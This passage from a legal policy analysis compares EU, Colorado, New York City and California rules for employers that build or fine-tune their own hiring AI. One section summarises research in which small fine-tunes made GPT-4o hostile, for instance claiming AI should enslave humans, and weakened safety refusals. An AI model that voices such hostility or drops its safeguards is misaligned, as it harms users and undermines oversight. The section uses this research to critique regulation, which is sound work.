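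Banks also get special treatment, because EU financial law already regulates how they govern themselves. A bank that complies with that law satisfies most of the Act's quality management duty, but it still needs procedures for risk management, monitoring and incident reporting that meet the Act's own requirements. Its financial supervisor normally enforces the Act as well. A bank that builds a credit-scoring model for itself still does its own conformity assessment.

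Most other systems face outside scrutiny only after launch, if at all. National market surveillance authorities can demand documents, investigate, and order a provider to withdraw a system. If a company has built the system on its own general-purpose AI model, the Commission's AI Office generally does this instead. A provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each country decides whether and how much its public authorities can be fined. This is a significant limit because many of the known failures happened in public bodies.

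Under the July 2026 amendment, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, request documents from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider or deployer if necessary. In the Dutch case, if the tax authority had been required to write records before launch, investigators could have checked its wrong answers against them.

### The exemption for minor tasks

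Article 6(3) takes some systems out of the high-risk category even though their use is on the list. The system must pose no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights, and it must do one of these things:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate applications
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless someone properly reviews it
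- prepare for an assessment, for instance by translating documents

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption from high-risk status. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate someone, including their likely performance at work, and a tool that ranks applicants by suitability does this. The employer's argument that its recruiters make the decisions would not help here, although it could help under the US "principal basis" test.

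The provider decides for itself whether a system qualifies for the exemption. It must record its reasoning before launch, show it to the authorities on request and register the system. An earlier version of the 2026 amendment would have dropped the registration requirement, but AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* lists its return among the terms of a political deal that May. The European Union did shorten the entry, removing the countries where the system is available and the summary of why the provider considers it exempt. The public will be able to see which of the four conditions a provider relies on, but not its reasons. That loss matters more for a system used only in-house than for a product that customers can examine, because the entry may be the only public sign that the in-house system exists.

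On 19 May 2026, after missing a February deadline, the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, the consultation runs until 23 July and the Commission plans to adopt the guidelines at the end of 2026. They will not be binding, but the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) considers the draft the Commission's most detailed material on the subject so far and a sign of how regulators are likely to enforce the rules.

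The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) makes the provider responsible for classifying its own system, under the authorities' supervision. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, as the provider describes it in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A provider cannot avoid a high-risk classification by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its examples and marketing promote those uses.

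That safeguard is weaker for an in-house tool, which has no marketing that outsiders could compare with its documentation. Suppose an employer documents its software as a general assistant for reading CVs, but its recruiters use it to decide whom to interview. Nobody outside the company would see the mismatch. An authority that investigated would have good evidence, however, because the users are the provider's own staff, and the company could hardly claim that a customer had misused its product.

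### New dates, and systems already in use

The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union adopted the amending regulation on 8 July, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before that deadline. It gives late standards and slow preparation by national authorities as the reasons for the delay. The deadlines now depend on the kind of system and on who uses it:

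| System | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| New system for a listed use, such as hiring or credit | From 2 December 2027 |
| New system that is, or is a safety part of, a regulated product | From 2 August 2028 |
| System already in use or on the market before the relevant date | Only after a significant change to its design |
| The same, but intended for use by public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest, even without a change |

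The third row is potentially a large loophole. An employer that launches its own ranking model (C) in November 2027 can use it indefinitely without a provider's or deployer's duties under the high-risk rules, as long as it does not significantly change the model's design. Discrimination and data protection law still apply, as do the Act's bans on certain practices.

Vendors benefit from this rule even more than own-use builders do. A vendor that lawfully sold or supplied one copy of a tool before the deadline can keep supplying copies of the same model as long as the design stays the same. An employer could therefore buy a tool in 2029 that has never met the Act's requirements.

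Whether an older system stays exempt depends on what counts as a significant change. The original Act's preamble equates this with a substantial modification. Article 3 defines that as a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance, or as a change to the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. This definition is hard to apply to a system launched before the deadline, because such a system has never had a conformity assessment. It is unclear whether an employer can retrain its model every year on new applications and remain exempt.

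The rule also discourages the usual remedy for a model that has decayed, which is to update it. An employer that wants to remain exempt has a reason to leave its model alone, or to make only small repairs when it needs a redesign.

Public authorities have a fixed deadline instead, which limits this problem for them. A benefits agency that built its own risk model years ago must make it comply with the Act by August 2030 or stop using it. Until then, the agency can keep using the model without the Act's documentation, registration or impact assessment, provided it does not significantly change the design.

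### Relief for smaller organizations

The amendment makes compliance easier for smaller firms. Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown SME status but have fewer than 750 employees, may document their systems on a simplified form that the Commission will draw up. Both may also scale their quality management to their size, and both face lower maximum fines. SMEs without partner or linked companies may simplify parts of their quality management further, an option that the original Act gave only to the smallest businesses.

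None of this relief depends on whether a company sells its system. A small vendor qualifies even if its hiring tool ranks applicants for dozens of employers, while a large employer that uses its own model on its own applicants does not. Small public bodies may fare worst, because the simplified form and the other concessions are for enterprises. The general rule that quality management should match an organization's size covers them, but a town council with 50 employees that builds its own benefits model probably has to complete the full documentation.

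## The EU AI Act and fine-tuned models

The employer that downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on past applications (B) made only a small part of what it uses. Whether the EU AI Act still treats it as the maker depends on two questions that people often confuse. One is whether the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the other is whether it becomes the provider of a general-purpose AI model, which can do many different tasks and be built into many systems. The model is the trained core, and the system adds the software that takes in applications and gives recruiters a ranked list. The law firm CMS's guide *General-purpose AI models* notes that the model and the system can have different providers and that duties may apply at both levels.

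The employer is the provider of the system. It is almost certainly not the provider of the model.

### How a customer becomes a provider

Under Article 25(1), an organization takes on a provider's duties for a system that someone else made if it does one of these things, as the European Commission summarises them in its draft guidelines on high-risk systems:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service, although a contract can allocate the duties differently.
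- It makes a substantial modification to such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, such as a general chatbot, so that it becomes high-risk.

The third trigger requires no training. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes a company that licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a recruiting tool on top of it. The tool sends the system a job description and a batch of CVs with a prewritten prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company has changed only the system's purpose, but that makes it the provider of a high-risk system.

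The employer in version B becomes a provider more directly. It downloaded a model rather than a finished system and built the ranking system itself, so it meets the ordinary definition of a provider, just as it would if it had trained the model from scratch (C). It has the same duties of conformity assessment, documentation and monitoring, regardless of how much it fine-tuned the model.

The harder case is an employer that gives all its staff a general-purpose assistant. Recruiters still rank applicants themselves but have the assistant summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this changes the assistant's purpose, and warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. The draft guidelines clarify this a little. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), they treat pointing a person to relevant data as possible preparation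 for a decision, but a specific recommendation or evaluation as a "decisive role". On that reading, the summaries are probably safe, but not comparisons that rate the candidates.

The assistant's vendor can also affect who is responsible. Under the draft, a system already counts as high-risk if its vendor presents it as broadly usable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, particularly where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. The vendor would then be the provider, and the third trigger would not apply, because it covers only systems that were not already high-risk. If the vendor clearly excludes hiring in all its materials, an employer that still uses the assistant to rank applicants takes on the provider's duties, so vendors have a good reason to exclude hiring.

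### What the original provider must hand over

Once a customer becomes the new provider under Article 25, the original provider no longer has a provider's duties for that system. It must still cooperate closely with the new provider, which according to Schnurr includes giving it the necessary information, the technical access it can reasonably expect, and other help with meeting the Act's requirements, especially the conformity assessment. The Act does not specify which documents the original provider must share or how far trade secrets limit this duty. It also does not appear to require the customer to tell the original provider about the modification, so a vendor may not know that it owes anyone help.

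A vendor can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. This exclusion can therefore both move the provider's duties to the employer and leave the employer without the vendor's help. Article 25(4) separately requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing on what help they will give, and it has no such exception. Schnurr considers it unclear which rule prevails.

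An employer that builds on an open-weight model may get even less information. Providers of general-purpose models normally have to give documentation to those who build on them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that publishers are exempt if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and meet further conditions, unless the model poses systemic risk, a category for the most advanced models. Exempt publishers must still provide a public summary of the training content. The employer therefore has to answer for the data behind its ranking system while knowing most of that data only from a summary. It can examine its own applications, but it will have to test the finished ranking thoroughly to make up for much of what it cannot find out about the original model.

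### When retraining counts as a substantial modification

The second trigger depends on what counts as a substantial modification, which also determines when an own-use builder must repeat its conformity assessment. Only an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or purpose qualifies. The modified system then counts as new and needs a new assessment. But under the Blue Guide, the EU's general guide to product rules, the provider need not repeat tests on aspects the change did not affect.

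So retraining is not automatically a substantial modification. Under Article 43(4), when a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance, assessed and documented do not count as substantial. Suppose the employer in version B wants to retrain its model every January on the past year's applications. In its first assessment, it can set out what data it will add, which tests it will repeat and how far the results may move. A January update within those limits needs no new assessment, but one that makes the ranking noticeably less accurate for older applicants than the plan allowed probably needs one.

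Schnurr illustrates the test with a retailer that buys a tool assessed for ranking outside candidates for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department starts using it to choose whom to promote, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. Together these changes are likely to be substantial, and they would make the retailer the provider. Schnurr then considers smaller changes, for which the answer is uncertain:

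- HR uses the tool for all the company's vacancies, with no other change.
- HR retrains it on the latest 12 months of applications, and its performance shifts slightly between demographic groups.
- HR adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own settings.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, which significantly changes the tool's accuracy.

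For most of these, whether a new assessment is needed depends largely on how broadly the provider wrote the first one. Schnurr calls this a strategic choice, because a broad assessment at the start means fewer new ones later. An own-use builder has particular freedom because it writes the plan for its own system, decides whether each later change fits the plan, and for most listed uses needs no outside body to approve either step. An employer could describe its retraining so loosely that no later change counts as unforeseen. An authority could object to such a plan, but it would probably examine the plan only if it had some other reason to look.

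Schnurr recommends keeping routine updates outside the rule, because providers might otherwise delay improvements to avoid a new assessment. Schnurr also suggests a periodic check, as a possible safeguard, on whether many small updates have added up to a substantial change. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the series, and companies like these would benefit from a narrow definition. The argument about updates is still sound, because an outdated hiring model can be worse for applicants than a retrained one. The periodic check seems most useful for in-house systems, which have no customers to notice a gradual decline.

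The Commission must settle some of this in guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification, which the Act requires it to issue (*Article 96*, online copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu). MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) reported that guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain would follow in 2026. The Commission was still preparing them in May 2026, and by early December no draft appeared to be public. The high-risk duties begin in about a year, and employers have no official examples of an acceptable retraining plan.

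### The one-third threshold for models

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explain when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model. They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A modifier becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third as much computation as was used to train the original model.

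The measure is the number of floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers. For many language models, the guidelines give a simple approximation:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it trains on. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token, with two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

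Suppose the employer downloads a model with 8 billion parameters that its publisher trained on 15 trillion tokens. The employer fine-tunes it on ten years of applications. At 10,000 applications a year and about 1,000 tokens each, that is about 100 million tokens.

| | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Threshold for becoming a provider | One third of that | 2.4 × 10²³ |
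| The employer's fine-tuning | 6 × 8 billion × 100 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ |

The employer is below the threshold by a factor of 50,000. To reach it, the employer would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, which is 500,000 years of applications at the present rate. Even ten passes over the same data would leave it below by a factor of 5,000.

If a fine-tuner doesn't know how much computation the original training took and can't estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ (about 3.3 × 10²²) if it does not. These fallback values can be stricter than the real threshold. For the employer's model, the fallback is about a seventh of the real threshold, but still about 7,000 times the computation the employer used.

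The Commission made the threshold relative because training on a given amount of data takes more computation for a larger model, so a fixed threshold would have covered minor changes to large models. It concedes that few modifications currently reach the threshold, which it describes as primarily forward-looking.

For a company that crosses the threshold, the ordinary duties cover only the modification. It must document what it changed and which new data it used, and its copyright policy and public summary of training content need to cover only those data. If the original model counts as posing systemic risk, the modified model does too, so the company must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against attack.

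These duties apply only to models placed on the market, but a company that keeps its model in-house may still have them. The Commission treats using a model in an internal process as placing it on the market if the process is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects people's rights, as ranking job applicants does. Other cases are less clear. Schnurr points out that a service for customers may come to depend on a back-office model even if the company never supplies the model to anyone.

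Some employers fine-tune a model through a vendor's online interface without holding its parameters. Either the employer or the vendor may then be the modifier, depending on the case. The guidelines suggest that control over the parameters may be an important factor.

### Small fine-tunes can change behaviour

An obvious criticism of the threshold is that a small amount of training can make a model much less safe. The Commission calls computation an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, and there is good evidence that it is also a poor proxy for how a model behaves. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. On selected questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave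 humans. The original model gave no such answers.

If each example had 500 tokens, fine-tuning the employer's 8-billion-parameter model on 6,000 of them would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, less than a millionth of the threshold. The researchers also fine-tuned a model on the same insecure code but changed the user's request to give a legitimate reason for it, such as a computer security class. That model did not become hostile. The two runs took nearly the same amount of computation, so no threshold based on computation could have separated them.

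Few employers would train a model on deliberately insecure code. But in a 2023 study, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that training on even ordinary, harmless examples made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, though less so than training on harmful examples did.

A lower threshold would do little about this. For most general-purpose models, becoming a provider brings duties about documentation and copyright, not a duty to make the model safe. Thousands more fine-tuners would have to document their changes, but few would have to fix anything. The threshold matters more for systemic-risk models, where crossing it does bring safety duties. The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could in principle treat a light fine-tune as a new model if it greatly increased the original's systemic risk. A company relying on the one-third figure would hardly expect that.

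For version B, the high-risk rules largely fill the gap. The employer must test the finished ranking system, including anything its fine-tuning changed, however little computation that took. Also, the most relevant danger for applicants is a model that has learned from past applications which kinds of people the company used to reject, rather than a hostile chatbot.

The gap is wider for uses that the Act does not list as high-risk. If a company fine-tunes a model to help its staff answer customers' letters, neither the high-risk rules nor the one-third test requires it to check whether fine-tuning weakened the model's safety behaviour. Running the same safety tests before and after fine-tuning would catch many such changes at a small cost, and the company would not need to estimate how much computation the fine-tuning used.

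## Colorado and New York City on an employer's own hiring tool

In 2024 Colorado passed a law that gave employers that build their own hiring tools a developer's duties but exempted them from most of the paperwork. In 2026, before that law took effect, the state replaced it with one that does not treat these employers as developers. The EU AI Act, by contrast, treats them as providers. New York City requires any employer that uses a hiring tool to get an independent audit, whoever built the tool.

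### Colorado's 2024 act

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* covered AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about someone's job, credit, housing, health care or similar matters. An organization could count as a system's developer without selling it, so the employer that trains its own ranking model (C) would have been both developer and deployer.

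An employer that built its own hiring tool would have had to take reasonable care, as both developer and deployer, to protect people from foreseeable risks of discrimination. A vendor would also have had to give its customers documentation covering the training data, the system's known limitations and how it had tested for discrimination. Colorado's act exempted a developer that was also the deployer from this duty unless it supplied the system to an unaffiliated deployer. The exemption makes some sense, since an own-use builder has no customer to inform. But the attorney general could also have demanded a vendor's documentation, and an own-use builder would have had none to provide.

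The employer would still have had an impact assessment, which contained much of the same information as the documentation. As a deployer, it had to complete one at least once a year and within 90 days of any substantial modification. The assessment had to describe the system's purpose, its inputs, any known risk of discrimination and what the employer had done about it, the measures used to evaluate performance, and the monitoring after launch. The employer also needed a risk management program and had to check every year that the system was not discriminating. With these duties in place, applicants would have lost fairly little from the documentation exemption.

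The act was stricter with builders than with buyers on one point. Employers with fewer than 50 staff could skip the risk management program and the impact assessment only if they did not train the system on their own data. A small firm that fine-tuned a model on its past applications (B) would have lost the exemption, while one that bought a finished tool (A) could have kept it.

The act was due to take effect in February 2026, but the legislature postponed it to the end of June. On 14 May, the governor signed a bill that repealed the act's provisions and enacted new ones, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026).

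### The 2026 act and the own-use exclusion

The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers automated decision-making technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking people. The employer's tool clearly meets this definition.

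Section 6-1-1701(8)(b) excludes from the definition of developer anyone who develops and uses such technology for internal purposes and does not make it available to another person for use in a consequential decision. Internal purposes include use by affiliates, so a corporate group could apparently run one model across dozens of subsidiaries without anyone having a developer's duties. One reason for going easier on organizations that build AI for their own use is that their faults do not spread to other organizations, but that reason is much weaker for such a group.

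The act requires little of vendors, which limits the effect of the exclusion. A developer must tell deployers the tool's purpose, the known categories of its training data, its limitations, and how to use and monitor it. It must also notify them of material updates and keep records for three years. The act does not require a vendor to test its tool for discrimination, register it or report incidents. *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*, by the law firm Davis Polk, lists mandatory risk management programs, impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care among the requirements the legislature dropped.

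An applicant loses more from the repeal of the impact assessment requirement than from the own-use exclusion. The 2024 act would have required someone at the employer to look for discrimination every year, but the 2026 act removed that duty without giving it to anyone else. Ordinary discrimination law still gives both vendors and employers a reason to look.

### What the employer still owes as deployer

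An employer that builds its own tool is still a deployer under the 2026 act, with the same duties as an employer that buys one:

- Notice: it must tell applicants, before it uses the tool on them, that it does so. A prominent notice where people apply is enough.
- Explanation: within 30 days of a decision that goes against someone, it must describe the decision and the tool's part in it in plain language. It must also explain the person's rights and how to ask for more information.
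- Correction: an applicant can have factual errors in her data corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores.
- Human review: if she asks, a trained person with authority to change the decision must reconsider it, "to the extent commercially reasonable".
- Records: the employer must keep enough to show that it complied, for at least three years after each decision.

Most of these duties help individual applicants after the decision, such as someone whose employment dates the software had misread. They would do much less about a fault like the one in Amazon's tool, which no applicant could detect from her own score.

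Human review could also be a lot of work. If one in twenty of the 9,500 applicants the employer rejects unread asked for a review, it would have 475 reviews to do, almost as many as the applications its recruiters read initially. The employer might then argue that reviewing them all is not commercially reasonable.

The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft that the attorney general's office published on 11 August, would require the employer to prove this. The draft lists factors to weigh, including the harm to the applicant, the employer's size and the cost of the review. It presumes that a review is reasonable only when someone has suffered a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, and a missed job interview probably does not qualify. The reviewer should, where feasible, be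 someone other than the original decision-maker or their subordinate. The reviewer may not use automated decision-making technology in the review and must answer within 45 days.

The act also affects who pays if an applicant wins a discrimination case. Courts must divide fault between developer and deployer according to each one's share in the violation. An employer that bought its tool (A) can try to shift some of the fault to the vendor. An employer that trained its own model (C) has no vendor to share the fault, which gives it a stronger reason to test the model than the disclosure rules do.

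### A gap in the right to an explanation

Section 6-1-1704(3)(b) appears to contain a drafting oversight. After an adverse decision, the deployer must give the applicant a way to find out the tool's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of the personal data it used. But the deployer owes this only "to the extent the deployer receives the necessary information from the developer". An employer that built its own tool has no developer, since the act says that the employer itself is not one. Read literally, the section requires that employer to disclose less than one that bought its tool, even though it knows more about the tool.

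A court might well refuse to read the limit that way. The limit presumably exists to protect employers that cannot get answers from their vendors, and an employer that builds its own tool does not have that problem. The limit also applies only to this group of details, not to the duties to describe the decision and the tool's role and to explain the applicant's rights.

The August draft rules repeat the limit in Rule 6.4(A), and their provisions on disclosures and applicants' rights do not mention self-built tools. They do fill most of the gap by other routes, however:

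- A deployer that cannot explain how its tool influenced the decision, or how the tool used the person's data, does not comply with the duty to describe the decision. This applies whoever built the tool.
- The explanation must give the principal reasons for the outcome. "Internal standards or policies" will not do. If a score was a principal reason, the deployer must disclose the score and the data behind it.
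- Rule 6.6 requires the deployer to provide the tool's name, version and developer, and the sources of its data, each by name. It does not repeat the limit.
- An applicant who asks for her data must receive her final rank or score too. The good candidate whom the employer ranked 4,000th would at least find that out.

In one of the draft's examples, an employer uses a tool to choose 10 of 87 applicants for interview and must inform the other 77. On the same basis, the employer with 10,000 applications would send at least 9,500 explanations a year, whichever version of the tool it used.

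That leaves a fairly narrow gap about the tool's identity and the origin of its data. But the gap still exists on paper, and an employer could argue that Rule 6.6 cannot require what the statute does not. The attorney general could settle the matter by stating, in one sentence, that an employer that built its own tool counts as having received whatever it knows.

A revised draft followed on 6 October. According to Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), the draft still requires deployers to name their data sources and presumes that they know the sources of any information a vendor uses on their behalf. If the final rules presume this of employers that buy their tools, an employer that built its own could hardly claim not to know its tool's data sources.

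### The xAI lawsuit and enforcement

The AI company xAI sued over the 2024 act in April 2026, a month before its repeal. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that enforcement is suspended as a result. It is unclear how far the suspension extends to the new act, whose duties are different and not yet in force. The attorney general's office seems to be preparing to enforce the new act. The October draft keeps the start date of 1 January 2027, which is also the office's deadline for adopting final rules. The accompanying letter promises only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapt.

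Only the attorney general can enforce the act's disclosure duties. Applicants cannot sue under the act, although they can still sue under discrimination law. Until 2030, the attorney general must normally give a violator 60 days to fix a curable violation before going to court. This grace period does not apply to knowing or repeated violations. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year of work on the act, assuming the department would need four-tenths of one extra employee.

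With so few staff, the office will depend heavily on complaints. For bought tools, it could start from a vendor's customer list and check whether each customer informs its applicants. It has no such list for self-built tools, and the act creates no register. If an employer builds its own tool and never posts a notice, a rejected applicant has no reason to complain, because she doesn't know software was involved.

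### What business and consumer groups want changed

Business groups object most to the timetable. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page had listed the revised draft for release by 23 September, but it came two weeks late. Crenshaw asks for at least 12 months between the final rules and the start of the duties, and for a published cost estimate. The complaint seems fair, because an employer cannot design its explanations until it knows what they must contain, and it may have only days to design them. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports similar objections from technology and banking groups at the 26 October hearing, along with worries about conflicts with existing law.

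They also disagree about which tools the rules should cover. The October draft presumes that a tool materially influenced a decision if its output was about the person, the decision-maker reviewed that output, and the decision was consistent with it. Crenshaw points out that this covers a recruiter who reads an application carefully and independently reaches the same conclusion as the software, so the presumption applies more often to more accurate tools. That is true, but the employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the recruiter reviewed the application independently. Without some presumption, employers could say in almost every case that a person made the decision, as US federal agencies can under the "principal basis" test. The dispute makes little difference to the 9,500 applicants whose applications nobody read.

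Some of the other business arguments are much weaker for self-built tools. The Chamber calls naming every data source unworkable for companies with long chains of vendors and data brokers, but an employer that trained a model on its own past applications knows where the data came from. The Chamber also wants employers to disclose categories of input data instead of scores, because people could use scores to work out how a model operates. This is a real concern for fraud detection, and to some extent for hiring, since applicants could learn which phrases raise their rank. But an applicant who sees only the categories "employment history" and "education" cannot tell whether the tool scored her incorrectly.

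The technology trade group CCIA's *Comments on Colorado ADMT Rulemaking* (2026) warns that ambiguous wording in the statute could discourage innovation and disrupt routine employment decisions. The law firm Fisher Phillips tells employers in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* that the August draft goes well beyond the statute.

Consumer groups have the opposite complaint. In July the privacy organization EPIC (2026), together with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, asked the attorney general to use the rules to close loopholes in the act. At the October hearing Kara Williams, a lawyer for EPIC, said that many of the draft rules "will allow deployers to continue to avoid responsibility". The gap in section 1704(3)(b) is a small example of what worries them. Their larger problem is that the attorney general can clarify the duties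 in the act but can't restore those the legislature removed, so even strict final rules on explanations are unlikely to bring back the yearly search for discrimination.

### New York City's bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have their automated screening tools tested for bias, at least by sex, race and ethnicity. Since July 2023, an employer may use such a tool to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

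The duty falls on the employer that uses the tool, no matter who built it. The city's rules bar anyone who works for the employer or the vendor, or who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, from auditing it. An employer that builds its own tool therefore cannot have an employee from another department audit it, as a US federal agency can. It must use an outside auditor, a check that a system without customers otherwise lacks.

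In practice, an employer that builds its own hiring tool may pay more for the audit because it bears the whole cost, while a vendor can commission one audit and share it with its customers. A customer that has already used the vendor's tool can rely on the shared audit only if its own data went into it. An employer that builds its own tool also has no records of real results before the first use, so the auditor must work with test data.

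The audit centres on a number called the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the group selected most often

Some tools score people instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median of everyone in the sample. Suppose that 6,000 of the employer's 10,000 applicants are men and 4,000 are women:

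| | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the 500 that recruiters read | 330 (5.5%) | 170 (4.25%) | 4.25 ÷ 5.5 = 0.77 |
| Scored above the median | 3,120 (52%) | 1,880 (47%) | 47 ÷ 52 = 0.90 |

Both rows describe the same model and the same applicants. Guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978 treated a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as a sign of discrimination. The employer fails that test on the first measure and passes comfortably on the second. If recruiters had read applications from men and women at the same rate, they would have read 200 from women, 30 more than they did.

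The city's rules call for the second measure when a tool produces scores, as a ranking tool usually does. That measure suits this employer poorly because the employer interviews nobody from the middle of the ranking. What matters is who reaches the top 5%, where small differences in average score between groups become larger. The rules set only a minimum, so an auditor could report both measures but doesn't have to.

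The audit has other limits. It must cover combinations of sex and race, but not age or disability, so it would miss a ranking that works worse for older applicants. It does not check whether the tool picks people who are good at the job. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although anyone who sued for discrimination could use that ratio as evidence.

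### How few employers published an audit

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audit results, as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to candidates.

The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools. Others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs, because the city's rules apply only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. The employer makes that judgement itself and need not tell anyone. Wright and colleagues chose their title because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law or is not covered by it.

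The employer with 10,000 applications would struggle to argue that it is exempt, since it excludes 9,500 people on the ranking alone. But it could keep quiet, and it has an incentive to do so. Publishing a bad ratio risks a lawsuit, while the penalty for not publishing starts at $500 and rises to at most $1,500 per violation. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so the total could become large if the city pursued it.

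There is little sign that New York City enforced its law on hiring tools in the first two years. A New York State Comptroller audit published in December 2025 found that the department responsible had received only two complaints between July 2023 and June 2025. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools did not reach the right department. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

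None of this evidence separates bought tools from self-built ones, so it can't show whether own-use builders comply more or less often. It does suggest what happens when a law depends, as Colorado's act will, on complaints from applicants who cannot see the tool. A simple remedy would be to require employers that use a tool but consider it outside the law to publish a line saying so. The EU requires something similar from providers that claim the exemption for minor tasks.

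### California's rules on automated decisions

California's rules on automated decision-making, made under the state's privacy law, also take effect on 1 January 2027. Their main duties fall on any business that uses the technology to make a significant decision, including one that built it. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the privacy association IAPP compares them with Colorado's in *A view from DC* (2026).

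California's rules cover fewer organizations than Colorado's act, which has no size threshold and includes nonprofits. They apply only to businesses that have revenue of about $28 million a year, process the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. They also apply only where technology substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not cover a decision if a person who understands the output reviews it together with other relevant information and has the authority to decide differently.

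On that test, the rules probably cover decisions on the 9,500 applications that nobody reads, but not on the top 500, which recruiters read and judge for themselves. The employer could avoid the rules entirely by having recruiters look properly at every application. That would be expensive, but it would also give applicants most of what the rules are meant to provide.

If the rules apply, the employer must tell applicants in advance how the tool works, what kinds of data affect its output and what part people play in the decision. Applicants can later ask how the tool processed their information and what it produced. The employer must generally also let them opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. According to Zweifel-Keegan, a hiring tool is exempt from this last duty if the employer uses it only to assess ability to do the job and it works for that purpose without unlawful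 discrimination. An employer relying on the exemption will need some evidence that its tool works, so the rule indirectly encourages testing.

The same package of privacy regulations requires a risk assessment from businesses that use such technology for significant decisions and from businesses that use people's data to train it. An employer that trains or fine-tunes a hiring model on past applications therefore has to assess both the training and the use. Colorado dropped its impact assessment requirement, so on this point California now requires more of an employer that builds its own tool.

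### The three versions under each law

Versions B and C come out the same under all four laws, at least in outline:

| Law | (A) Bought tool | (B) Fine-tuned model or (C) model trained in-house |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado 2024 act, never in force | Vendor: reasonable care, documentation. Employer: reasonable care, risk program, yearly impact assessment | Employer: reasonable care, risk program, yearly impact assessment |
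| Colorado 2026 act | Vendor: documentation. Employer: notice, explanation, correction, human review, records | Employer: notice, explanation, correction, human review, records |
| New York City | Employer: independent audit, which it may share with other customers; notice | Employer: independent audit of its own; notice |
| California | Employer: risk assessment of the use, notice, access to information | Employer: risk assessment of the use and the training, notice, access to information |

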